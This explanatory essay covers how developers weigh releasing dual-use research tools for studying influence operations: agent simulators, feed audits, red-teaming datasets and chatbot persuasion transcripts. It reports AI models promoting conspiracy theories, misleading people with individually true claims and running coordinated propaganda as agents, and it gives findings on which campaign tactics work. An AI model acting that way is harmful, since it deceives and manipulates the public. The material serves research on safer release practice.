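# Deciding how to release research tools that could help run influence operations

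## What these tools are and who decides on their release

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert campaign to change what a public sees, believes or talks about. Governments run them against other countries and their own citizens, and politicians and hired firms run them too. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines the term only by its covert or deceptive method, whether the message is true or false and whoever is behind it. Some operations try to persuade people, some mobilise those who already hold a belief, and others only distract from an unwelcome story by filling the conversation with other material. They commonly use invented personas, fake news sites and accounts that make a message look more popular than it is. Between 2016 and the start of 2023, Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred such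 operations from their platforms.

It is harder to say how much these campaigns achieve. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Researchers can trace that effect because neither event would have happened otherwise. For most campaigns they can count only clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues consider inadequate proxies for influence.

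People often meet this material through a recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees. Platforms differ and keep much of the detail private, but a common design gathers candidate posts, estimates how likely the user is to like, answer or hide each one, and combines the weighted estimates into a score. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Suppose a platform counts a like as 1, a reply as 5 and a hide as −20 (invented numbers). A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a hide scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18. Another post with chances of 14%, 0.5% and 0.2% scores 0.125 and appears lower down.

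Gaming means producing signals, such as coordinated likes or blocks, so that a recommender system promotes or buries content it otherwise would not. If a group of accounts replies to the rival post until the software raises its estimated probability of a reply from 0.5% to 2%, that post's score rises to 0.20 and the two posts swap places in the ranking, although no ordinary user has changed their mind about either. Campaigns can also exploit a platform's other rules. One supporting the Tanzanian government filed false copyright complaints against activists' accounts before Twitter removed the campaign in 2021.

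### Three kinds of research tool

Researchers who study influence operations rarely have inside access to platforms, so they build their own tools. One such tool is the simulator, a model of a social network, now often with AI agents as its users, on which researchers can test campaigns and defences. In *IO Factory*, for example, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran simulated campaigns among up to 100,000 agents and compared each with a matched run without a campaign. Defenders can practise on a simulator, but an attacker could also use one to rehearse a campaign and discard weak versions before a real platform had a chance to notice them.

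An audit tool is software that probes a live platform from outside, for example with test accounts or a browser extension, to learn how it ranks content. Outsiders can use it to check a platform's claims about how it works, but anyone who learns which signals raise content in the ranking also learns which signals to fake. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, acknowledges that manipulators could repurpose its method for finding high-value targets.

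A red-teaming dataset is a collection of attack attempts and their outcomes, which developers use to test a system's defences. The successful attempts show where those defences fail, which is useful to both developers and attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests AI models against attempts to talk them out of their safety rules, treats the danger as greatest where an attack carries over from one system to another, works at scale, or hits models that nobody can patch centrally. It bases disclosure decisions on whether the material only documents a weakness or significantly reduces the effort, skill or money needed to exploit it.

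### Why the same simulation serves both sides

Tools like these are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) describes this problem for simulations with AI agents. A model of the crowd at a large event can expose weak points in an evacuation plan, but it can also help someone cause as much disruption as possible. A model of how immigrants respond to policy can improve support services, or it can help nativist leaders find the harshest workable deportation strategy. The technology is the same in each case, and the paper attributes the difference to the power relation between the institution that runs the model and the people it represents. It concludes that simulations that let policymakers test interventions and anticipate side effects can also optimise manipulation and social control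 across a whole society.

A more realistic simulator would help both officials and covert campaigners, because both want to know which message or measure will move a population. Luo and colleagues add that realism is very hard to confirm, since nobody can observe the outcomes that never happened. Olejnik and colleagues caution that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. Without knowing whether a simulator predicts how real audiences respond, nobody can tell how much it would help an official or an attacker.

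Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for simulating groups of people. Nobody should treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical output, simulate a population without its participation, or simulate without accountability. Accountability requires a traceable record of who decided what, validation by someone other than the party that commissioned the work, and a way for affected people to contest the result. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and validated a simulation and how others have used it.

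Such conditions can bind an official who has to defend a decision in public, but not a covert operator who has a copy of the code. Luo and colleagues say they mean to limit the use of simulations in consequential decisions, not the technology itself. Somebody has to decide separately, before the release, who gets a copy.

### The range of choices

Six basic choices are open, and a developer can make a different one for each separable piece of a release.

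| Choice | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Posts the finding, code, data and prompts for anyone to take | Nobody can call the material back |
| Partial publication | Posts some pieces, such as aggregate results, and holds back others | Other researchers cannot fully check the work, and a skilled reader may rebuild what is missing |
| Staged release | Publishes in steps, with a check for misuse before each next step | Covert misuse may not show up in time |
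| Vetted access | Gives material only to people whose identity, purpose and safeguards someone has checked | Checking takes work and invites complaints of gatekeeping |
| Private report only | Informs whoever can fix the weakness and publishes nothing | The recipient may do nothing, and nobody else can tell |
| No release | Keeps everything | Defenders gain nothing, and attackers may find the weakness anyway |

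Release options also differ in timing. Partnership on AI, a coalition that works on responsible AI practice, describes developers who announce a release date in advance, who wait for a trigger such as a similar paper from another group, or who only set a date to reconsider. It expects that publishing as openly as possible will be responsible in most cases. In its view, restricting release seldom prevents misuse permanently, but it makes misuse more laborious, reduces the number of people able to attempt it, and allows time to prepare.

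Recent work on persuasion and manipulation often combines partial publication with vetted access. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), the researchers commit to depositing aggregate results, the 280 claims from the experiment and de-identified data on participants. They hold back the fully labelled collection of claims, the briefings on persuasion strategies, and the prompts and scripts that generated new claims. Other researchers can request these from the team, which made the material and will itself weigh each applicant's credentials, purpose and commitment to limiting misuse.

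The AI search audit drew a similar line for different reasons. Its researchers published their measurements because a commercial market for this kind of manipulation already exists, because defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and because nobody can judge the size of a problem without evidence. They withheld the templates that generate content. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for scoring persuasive language, leans towards openness and treats transparency as a safeguard in itself, since people who can see how a persuasive text works can also criticise it. That case is easier to make for a tool that scores text than for one that writes it, though a propagandist could still use the scores to choose between drafts.

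### Who decides

Authors are the first to decide whether to release a tool, and often the only ones. Partnership on AI points out that researchers rarely have training in risk assessment or in the social science needed to forecast social harm. Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that researchers who are aware of a risk often don't act on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, found that 57% of the papers acknowledged the dual-use problem and 15% reported concrete countermeasures. Some authors may have taken precautions they didn't report, because 43% of the papers released no code and gave no security reason for withholding it.

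Employers can add an internal review, which ranges from a checklist to approval in several stages. Publicity and career rewards favour release, but a company can also withhold a tool to protect its intellectual property and say it is worried about misuse.

Funders have more leverage because they can attach conditions to a grant. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) asks applicants to identify possible misuse and explain how they will prevent it, and it allows them to publish only part of their results. A project that breaks these obligations can lose some or all of its grant. The note's worked examples concern a reconstructed virus and airport security. It doesn't mention influence operations, but it does list profiling technologies that could be used to harass or intimidate people. Funders can also push for release. Partnership on AI describes a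 team that discovers serious risks halfway through a project whose grant requires it to publish everything.

In the United States, federal rules steer ethics boards away from the question of whether to release these tools. Under the regulation on human research, as published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), a review board can approve, require changes to or reject a study, but the regulation instructs it not to weigh the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board can therefore protect the volunteers in a persuasion experiment, but it isn't responsible for considering how others might later use the prompts. If a simulator's users are all AI agents, there may be no human subjects for a board to protect.

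Germany has committees with a wider brief. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, count at least 122 that deal with the ethics of security-relevant research. Such research includes work that others could misuse against human dignity, freedom or peaceful coexistence, so it could include research on influence operations. The committees considered at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023 and voted outright against nine. Their votes are advisory, and the researcher remains responsible. The joint committee that supports them was still in place in December 2025, according to the Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research* page.

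Journals and conferences control publication, and their rules may favour openness. For its 2027 security symposium, the computing association USENIX expects authors to make their code and data public once it accepts their paper. It allows exceptions, including for "adversarial risk", and asks authors to show reviewers the withheld material in confidence where they can. Authors must explain anything they do not share. The symposium no longer requires an ethics appendix but strongly recommends one, and the programme committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

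Platforms do not normally approve publications, but they control much of the data researchers need, and only they can fix their own ranking systems. Their response therefore affects what a careful author can safely publish.

As of December 2026, judging by the scope of existing rules, no single body or rule appears to cover all these decision-makers for influence research. The newest rule, described on ASPR's page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took effect as US policy in July. It bars federal money for the most dangerous biological experiments and covers only the life sciences. Luo and colleagues, writing in April, knew of no widely adopted boundaries on the use of AI-agent simulations. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for judging hazardous information,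 but for AI safety research in general.

### The order of the decision

Without a common rule, the sequence in which a developer takes the questions matters a good deal, because some answers depend on others.

1. List the parts. A finding, a set of prompts and a working simulator give an attacker very different things, so a single verdict on the whole package will be wrong for some of it.
2. Estimate two quantities for each part: the added misuse, meaning the harm that a release makes possible beyond what attackers could do without it (often called marginal risk), and the gain for defenders.
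3. Tell those who can fix the weakness. Computer security has a norm for this, coordinated disclosure, under which the finder reports privately and publishes after an agreed or fixed delay. A repair lowers the risk of everything that comes out later. Sometimes there is nobody to tell: Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, where the weakness lies in human eyesight.
4. Seek review from people who gain nothing from publication, early enough for their answer to change the plan.
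5. Choose an access route for each part from the six above.
6. Watch what happens and revise. A developer can open up restricted material at any time but can hardly withdraw what others have already copied, so a doubtful estimate at the second step is a reason to start with the narrower route.

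## Listing what a release contains and what each part gives to whom

A release part is any piece that a developer could hold back while publishing the rest. Research tools for studying influence operations usually have up to nine of these parts. The finding is the result, and the method description explains how the researchers reached it. The code runs the tool. Prompts are the instructions given to a language model, and parameter settings are the values chosen for a run, such as the number of agents and how often each one acts. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without anyone's permission. Transcripts record what people or agents wrote. Personal data is anything that could identify a real person. A dashboard lets visitors explore results on a screen.

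These parts are rarely in separate files. Prompts often appear inside the code, so cutting them from an appendix doesn't withhold them if the code is released unchanged. Personal data can go unnoticed in a transcript or a simulated user's biography. A developer therefore has to go through the files to list what a release contains, because the article's headings won't cover everything.

The list should then state what each part gives to an attacker planning a covert campaign, to a defender such as a platform's security team, and to a scientist who wants to check the study by rerunning it.

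| Part | Attacker | Defender | Replicating scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Learns which kind of campaign looks worth trying | Learns which threat to prepare for | Has a claim to test |
| Method description | Has a plan for rebuilding the tool, given skill and time | Can judge whether the result applies to their platform | Can look for design flaws, but can seldom repeat the study exactly |
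| Code | Saves the building work and can try out variants | Can try defences against the same campaigns | Can rerun the study and find errors |
| Prompts | Has instructions to adapt | Can test filters and an AI model's refusals | Can see exactly what the model received |
| Parameter settings | Skips some trial and error | Learns at what level of activity to expect trouble | Needs them for an exact rerun |
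| Model weights | Can run the model in private and strip out its safeguards | Can study the model without its maker's help | Keeps the same model after its maker retires it |
| Transcripts | Has examples of what worked, which could also train another model | Can train detectors and write corrections | Can recheck how the researchers classified and counted |
| Personal data | Has real people to target | Gains little | Can check results for subgroups, often from de-identified data |
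| Dashboard | Grasps the results quickly, and gains far more if visitors can launch new campaigns | Can show the threat to colleagues who don't write code | Can check a pattern at a glance, but not recompute it |

### Code, prompts and a dashboard in the open

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which 50 AI agents use a small imitation of X. Ten are operators, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 play ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In each of 50 rounds, the agents see recommended posts and can post, reply, re-share or stay silent. All run on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model whose weights anyone can download.

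The experiment has three settings, which differ in how closely the operators work together. In the first, the operators know only the common goal. In the second, they also know who their teammates are. In the third, they hold a private discussion every five rounds, and a separate agent turns their proposals into a joint plan. Orlando and colleagues ran each setting ten times and averaged the results.

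| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Density of the network among operators (1 = every possible link in use) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Overlap in what two operators re-shared (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
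| Re-shares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

The operators formed a tighter group once they knew their teammates, and planning sessions made it hardly any tighter. The effect on ordinary agents is less certain. In the first setting, the hashtag's share had a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs, more than the gap between 0.42 and 0.54. Orlando and colleagues had too few runs to test that difference for significance. Ordinary agents did not adopt the hashtag sooner, or after seeing it fewer times, when the operators were better organised. A larger check with 500 agents, 100 of them operators, gave the same general pattern, but with only one figure per setting and no measure of spread.

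Almost every part of this study is public. The code and an interactive dashboard are on Zenodo, an open research archive, and the prompts are in the paper's appendix. The paper is licensed under CC BY 4.0, so anyone can copy and adapt it with credit. Orlando and colleagues write in their ethical statement that the work emphasises theory, aggregate patterns and simulation over "actionable prescriptions for real-world campaigns". This description of the whole release fits some parts better than others.

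It mostly holds for the findings. The comparison does imply that a campaign run by AI agents can do without planning meetings, but the evidence comes from a toy network. The paper also lists the five strategies the agents settled on in their planning sessions, with quotations from the agents. These amount to recommendations for running a campaign, but Orlando and colleagues point out that they closely mirror real operations, so an experienced operator would learn little from them.

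Defenders gain more from the findings. In *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, Ballon (2026) reports that the researchers advise platforms to look less at single posts and more at whether accounts share the same material and quickly reinforce one another. The overlap figures in the table illustrate that advice, since the operators' re-sharing overlapped about two and a half times as much as ordinary agents' did, even when the operators didn't know their teammates.

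The claim is weakest for the prompts. The appendix contains the operators' instructions, with blanks for the topic, the candidate and the hashtag. An attacker could fill in the blanks and use the instructions, so they are prescriptions. But they are only a few paragraphs long, and someone used to working with language models could write something similar without help.

For a scientist checking the study, however, the prompts may be the most valuable part. Orlando and colleagues explain that the settings differ only in what information the operators have, and that none includes explicit coordination guidelines. But the printed prompt for the second setting names the teammates and also requires operators to coordinate with them. The rise from 0.83 to 0.96 could therefore come from that instruction as much as from the names, which undercuts the headline result that revealing teammates is enough.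 Ballon's article repeated that result for the general public. A reader with only the findings and the method description could not have spotted the problem.

An attacker could use the code to rehearse a campaign. The code imitates a platform, and the paper describes no link to a live one, so a real campaign would still need accounts and a way past moderators. Rehearsal is also slow. Each round took about an hour of computing, so at that rate one run takes about 50 hours and the thirty main runs take 1,500. Few scientists will run a machine for two months to check the results, which is a reason to publish records of the runs along with the code. The records would also resolve a discrepancy in the number of runs, which is three in one appendix caption and ten in the main text.

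Orlando and colleagues had no weights to release, since Llama was already public. They reported that smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, often struggled to write convincing campaign material. Attackers can use this finding to decide which models to avoid, and defenders can use it to estimate how much computing power to expect behind a campaign. Small models improve quickly, though, so the information will become outdated.

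The dashboard adds little for an attacker. It replays the network as it evolves and shows the agents' posts and stated reasons. Visitors can watch the campaigns the researchers ran but apparently cannot start their own.

Personal data needs more care than the study's ethical statement suggests. Orlando and colleagues state that the study involved no personally identifiable information, but the ordinary agents' profiles are based on real Twitter users in a public dataset on the 2020 US election. A summary of someone's background and political leaning can identify that person even without a name. Before posting code like this, a developer should check whether it includes the profile files.

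### What a text conveys without its code

A group at the University of Murcia built a larger simulator but released much less. In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 agents on an imitation network. They varied the attackers' share of accounts from 0% to 45% in seven steps and ran each setting five times. They compared three types of campaign, which introduce a new story, amplify an already popular one, or reply to a popular one to undermine it.

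The new story reached more than 80% of the other agents only when attackers held 30% of the accounts. Amplification reached most of the network at every share of attacker accounts, but agreement with the popular story was already rising and the attackers added little to it. Replying did best on both reach and effect on agreement. When attackers held 4% of the accounts, it reached over 90% of the other agents in four runs out of five, and it turned rising agreement with the original story into falling agreement.

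The article doesn't link to code or print its prompts, though a separate paper describes the simulation framework. The article does rank the three campaign types by reach and by effect on belief, and it gives the share of accounts at which each one starts to work. An attacker can use this to choose what to try first without running any simulations. The article also breaks each campaign into ordered steps, labelled with entries from DISARM, a public catalogue of disinformation techniques, and names the four components of each prompt.

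The scientist who wants to check the ranking is worse off. Buitrago López and colleagues measured belief by having a language model answer five questions about the story on each agent's behalf, before and after the agent saw the attackers' posts. This gives two lists of five numbers between 0 and 1. They normalised both lists and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. If normalising means dividing each list by its sum, as it usually does, the score can miss a large change in belief. An agent whose five answers all rise from 0.3 to 0.9 has swung from doubt to near-certainty, but both lists become 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and the score is zero. The divergence also doesn't show the direction of a change, so it cannot distinguish persuasion from backlash. The article's plots of average agreement avoid both problems, and the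 ranking seems to be based mainly on those. Only the code would show how the score was computed.

The text does disclose another weakness in the ranking. Each campaign type had a different subject: immigration for the new story, relations between China, Europe and the United States for amplification, and the war in Ukraine for the replies. Buitrago López and colleagues warn that nobody can fully separate the effect of the method from that of the topic. A critic with the code could run all three on one subject to isolate the effect of the method. An attacker doesn't need that certainty and may be content with the uncertain ranking. In this case, withholding the code, whatever the reason, hinders the critic more than the attacker.

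The Murcia agents run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the simulator reaches through Google's online service. Google can therefore refuse a user, which offers some protection against misuse. It can also retire the model, which could make an exact rerun impossible.

### Transcripts of real persuasion

Transcripts from experiments on people are a different kind of part from either simulator, because they include real people whose minds changed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans across four studies to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

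In the first study, the chatbot was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards trained away. It raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. In the third study, an extra instruction to use only accurate claims cut the rise to about 4.6 points, while the fall stayed near 11. The fourth study used newer models, one of which, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

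The release includes almost all of the study's materials. Anyone can browse the conversations in a public web app. The code, the processed data and the exact prompts are in a repository on OSF, a site where researchers share their materials. The researchers could not have posted the weights of the model with its safeguards removed, because it is a version of GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not publish. Withholding that model would have protected little anyway, because the standard version complied so readily.

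The prompts could help both influence operations and defenders. One set tells the chatbot to persuade and permits it to lie. Another contains the instruction to stick to accurate claims, which any company running a chatbot could copy. A third was used in the follow-up conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims, which in the first study left people's belief 5.8 points lower than where it started. Publishing only the second and third sets would give defenders most of what they can use directly, but scientists could not rerun the harmful half of the experiment.

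The transcripts are harder to judge. In roughly half, a chatbot argues for a theory, and an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Combined with each participant's scores, the transcripts could show which arguments persuaded people, and an attacker could use them to train or select persuasive text. A defender could use the same data to write better corrections and to study how a chatbot misleads with statements that are individually true, a tactic fact-checkers find hard to catch. Costello and colleagues saw this tactic most clearly when they had forbidden the chatbot to lie. Scientists could use the transcripts to recheck the automated fact-checking, which another AI model performed.

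These files may also contain personal details, because participants explained in their own words what they half believed and why. A participant might have mentioned a workplace or an illness, for example. Removing names from a spreadsheet leaves those details in, so someone has to read or search the conversations before they go online.

*Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* is a narrower release, made by Costello, Pennycook and Rand for their 2024 experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories. It holds de-identified tables and supporting files, but no raw survey exports or runnable code. The narrower release doesn't mean the team saw more danger in this earlier study, in which the AI only argued against the theories. Tables can be released on their own, and they let readers check the arithmetic without giving them a persuasion system.

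### Measurements of a live feed

An audit of a platform has different parts. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 test accounts on X from early October to mid-November 2024, around the US presidential election. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, thirty followed right-leaning ones, thirty followed a balanced mix, and thirty followed nobody. The accounts never liked or replied to anything. A program collected the 9.79 million posts that X recommended to them.

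Accounts that followed nobody saw more from the right than from the left. Among the twenty users X recommended to them most, right-leaning ones made up 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Partisan accounts saw more of their own side and less of the other. To measure this, Ye and colleagues counted how often a user's posts appeared per 1,000 recommended posts, giving more weight to posts near the top of the feed. They then compared partisan with balanced accounts:

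amplification = (exposure in partisan feeds + 1) ÷ (exposure in balanced feeds + 1) − 1

A user whose weighted exposure is 2 in left-leaning feeds and 1 in balanced ones gets (2 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) − 1, or 50%. Because of the added 1, a doubling from 0.05 to 0.1 comes out at only about 5%. The weighting assumes, based on studies of TikTok and YouTube, that the top fifth of a feed receives 70% of the attention. Another scientist who wants to change the added 1 or the attention weighting needs the collected posts.

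The 2024 version of the paper doesn't link to data or code, but it describes how the researchers set up the test accounts and lists the most recommended users by name, with their profile texts and follower counts. Ye and colleagues justify naming these users by saying that they are all public figures and the information is public. An attacker could use the list to see whose posts reach the most people, and the paper mentions foreign operations that paid political influencers. The paper is much less useful to someone who wants to push a post up the ranking, because the test accounts were passive and the audit cannot show which likes or replies would affect a post's position. Twitter's partial release of its ranking code in 2023 is more relevant for that purpose.

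Defenders and the public get a rare outside measurement of a feed that only X can see in full. For scientists trying to replicate the work, the missing data matters more than the missing code, because they could write another collection program but could not go back and collect the feed of October 2024. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) also notes that Twitter's data interface used to support audits of this kind and no longer does. The collected posts are therefore the part of the release worth the most effort to preserve, though they also contain the most text written by other people.

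### How far simulated results carry over

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara also co-authored the 50-agent simulator study, and comparing it with the audit shows one reason simulator results may not transfer to a real platform. In the simulator, half of each agent's feed comes from accounts it follows and the other half is drawn at random from everyone else. In the audit, recommendations from outside a user's network favoured a few popular accounts and, for partisan users, accounts on the same side. The Murcia network has no recommender system, so its agents see only the accounts they follow. A campaign that does well in the simulator or the Murcia network has therefore not been tested against the software that decides what real people see.

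Neither simulator has moderators or suspends accounts. Both are also small, with a high share of attackers. Operators make up a fifth of the agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulator, which they acknowledge is more than in real operations. In the Murcia team's simulator, the share ranges from 4% to 45%, and even 4% would be four million accounts on a platform with 100 million.

Inferring people's beliefs from a language model is a deeper problem, because the model generates answers that a person with a given profile might plausibly give, and nobody has checked those answers against the person. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a tendency for simulated people to converge on the most likely response, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies on the question find less variation among simulated people than among real ones. That variation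 matters a great deal for persuasion. In the first conspiracy study, people who heard the case for a theory moved 13.6 points on average, but 7% moved 40 points or more. A simulator whose agents all respond alike would miss that 7%, who may be the people a campaign is looking for.

Results can also change with a prompt's wording or from one run to the next. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) lists both among the sources of error, along with cultural bias in the model. Testing agents against records of real users' behavior would help, and *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) makes such testing a condition for relying on them.

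The experiments on people have limits too. The participants were undecided, chose the topic themselves and gave a chatbot their attention in a study that took over twenty minutes. People scrolling a feed may not give a post that much attention. The chatbot's case for a theory also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards. But the belief scores came from people, so an attacker can learn more about real audiences from the transcripts and prompts of such an experiment than from anything the two simulators produced.

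That could change with the next version. Orlando and colleagues plan to ground their simulator in data from verified influence operations, and Buitrago López and colleagues want to calibrate theirs against real-world traces. A calibrated simulator would have the same parts, but its parameter settings would contain information about how real audiences behave. The public audit findings could already help someone replace the random half of the feed with something closer to X. A developer therefore has to redo the list for each new version and include what other people's releases would add.

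## Estimating how much misuse a release would add and how much defence it would gain

For each part on the list, the developer needs to estimate how much misuse its release would add and how much it would help defenders. Both estimates depend on what misusers and defenders already know and can do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks the problem into questions that a researcher can try to answer before publishing. The paper followed an argument about GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software carry over to AI.

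### Who would learn something new

Publishing research adds little misuse if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Attackers must also be able to absorb and apply the knowledge. That depends on whether they read research at all, how much more money and skill they would need, and whether knowledge meant for defence also helps an attack. For example, a bot's owner can learn what to avoid from a detailed description of a bot detector.

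Publication therefore matters most to people of moderate ability. An amateur who can't run the code gains nothing from it, and a state agency with its own AI researchers could write something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them the "Goldilocks zone", where people are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it alone. The zone is different for each part of a release. A new insight mostly helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker teams, since a strong team could rebuild it from the paper. Model weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model.

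Defenders, too, may already know what the paper contains or be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread. A change in public habits is harder to spread than a fix to a website's code, because it has to reach millions of people, while the website's owner can make the fix in one place.

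The estimate of added misuse depends heavily on whether it allows for what other groups would publish anyway. Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish something similar, so their own release changes little. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to set this argument aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to take. Suppose ten laboratories have built similar simulators and each expects the others to publish. Each estimates that its own release would add almost no misuse, so all ten release. The rule prevents this only if most of them follow it. If just one laboratory holds back, it loses the credit for publishing, and attackers get a simulator from one of the other nine. A developer who can talk to the other groups should do so, and one who can't could reasonably make the estimate both with and without the releases it expects from them.

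### Why persuasion is harder to patch than software

A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may already know about a given flaw. Under those conditions, it usually makes sense to publish a flaw once the company has had time to fix it, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept this for software.

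In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He acknowledged that no simple countermeasure fully worked, short of giving up the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often exploits the ordinary ways people deal with one another, which are even harder to replace. Their example is a gang that used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody would want to change that. Warning the public about fake text also has a drawback, because people who learn to distrust what they read may also distrust true reports.

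They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This conclusion covers only security. A release can also advance science or help outsiders hold a laboratory to account, and those benefits may outweigh a loss in security.

Rowan Zellers and his colleagues, by contrast, released Grover, a model they had designed to write fake news. They argued that malicious actors would easily build their own models, that defenders need to study the attack, and that secrecy is weak protection. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made a similar case for publishing his company's language model. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published it to show how easily an attacker could do the same.

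Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a paper of no use to a state may still help a less well-equipped attacker, such as a small firm. They also point out that defenders can make the same discoveries independently. Facebook employs many AI researchers, so a large platform may well have found the weakness already and would then learn little from publication. Grover's detector also had limits. When its makers discarded the articles it caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them.

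Events since 2020 have supported Zellers's argument on text generation. Anyone can now get fluent propaganda from a general chatbot, so withholding a model of GPT-2's quality would protect nobody. His argument is weaker for a simulator calibrated on real audiences, because no such simulator is freely available.

In influence research, the balance between misuse and defence also depends on the kind of weakness a study finds. If an audit finds that an easily produced signal lifts posts in a feed, the platform can change its ranking code centrally, and publishing after the fix does little harm. If an experiment finds which arguments change people's minds, no equivalent fix exists. Defenders can use the finding to write better corrections, but attackers can apply it directly.

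### Turning the questions into an estimate

The framework contains no numbers, but a developer can turn it into two short multiplications. The first is for attackers:

added misuse = actors able and willing × change in the chance that they have the capability × harm per use

The first term leaves out people who couldn't use the part even if they had a copy. The second is the chance that an actor has the capability after a release, minus the chance without one. If actors would use the capability repeatedly, the harm has to include every use. The defensive gain has the same form:

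defensive gain = defenders able and willing to act × change in the chance that they have a working countermeasure × harm each one would then prevent

Both results need the same unit of harm and the same period.

Here is an example in which every number is invented. A team has calibrated a simulator on records of real campaigns and is considering whether to post the code. Forty firms that sell covert campaigns could use it and would want to. The release would raise each firm's chance of getting a simulator this good within two years from 20% to 50%. A firm with the simulator would cause 20 extra units of harm, where one unit is the harm done by a small campaign that few people notice. The added misuse is 40 × 0.30 × 20 = 240 units.

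On the defensive side, five platform security teams would study the code. They already have good staff, so the release would raise each team's chance of finding a working countermeasure only from 30% to 35%. Each countermeasure would prevent 400 units of harm. The defensive gain is 5 × 0.05 × 400 = 100 units, so on these guesses the research team should not post the code.

The guesses could be wrong, however. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their best guess.

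| Input (all invented) | Best guess | Plausible range | Result across the range | Can it reverse the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms able and willing | 40 | 20 to 80 | Added misuse 120 to 480 | No |
| Change in the firms' chance | 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.60 | Added misuse 16 to 480 | Yes |
| Extra harm per firm | 20 | 10 to 40 | Added misuse 120 to 480 | No |
| Security teams able and willing | 5 | 3 to 8 | Defensive gain 60 to 160 | No |
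| Change in the teams' chance | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.30 | Defensive gain 20 to 600 | Yes |
| Harm each team prevents | 400 | 200 to 800 | Defensive gain 50 to 200 | No |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs that are hardest to guess matter most. Here, those are the changes the release makes to each side's chances. Someone who follows the trade might know the number of firms to within a factor of two, but Zellers and his critics disagreed about whether those firms would get a simulator anyway. The added misuse and the gained defence balance when the release raises the firms' chance by 12.5 percentage points. A developer should therefore spend most of the available time finding out what attackers and defenders could already do.

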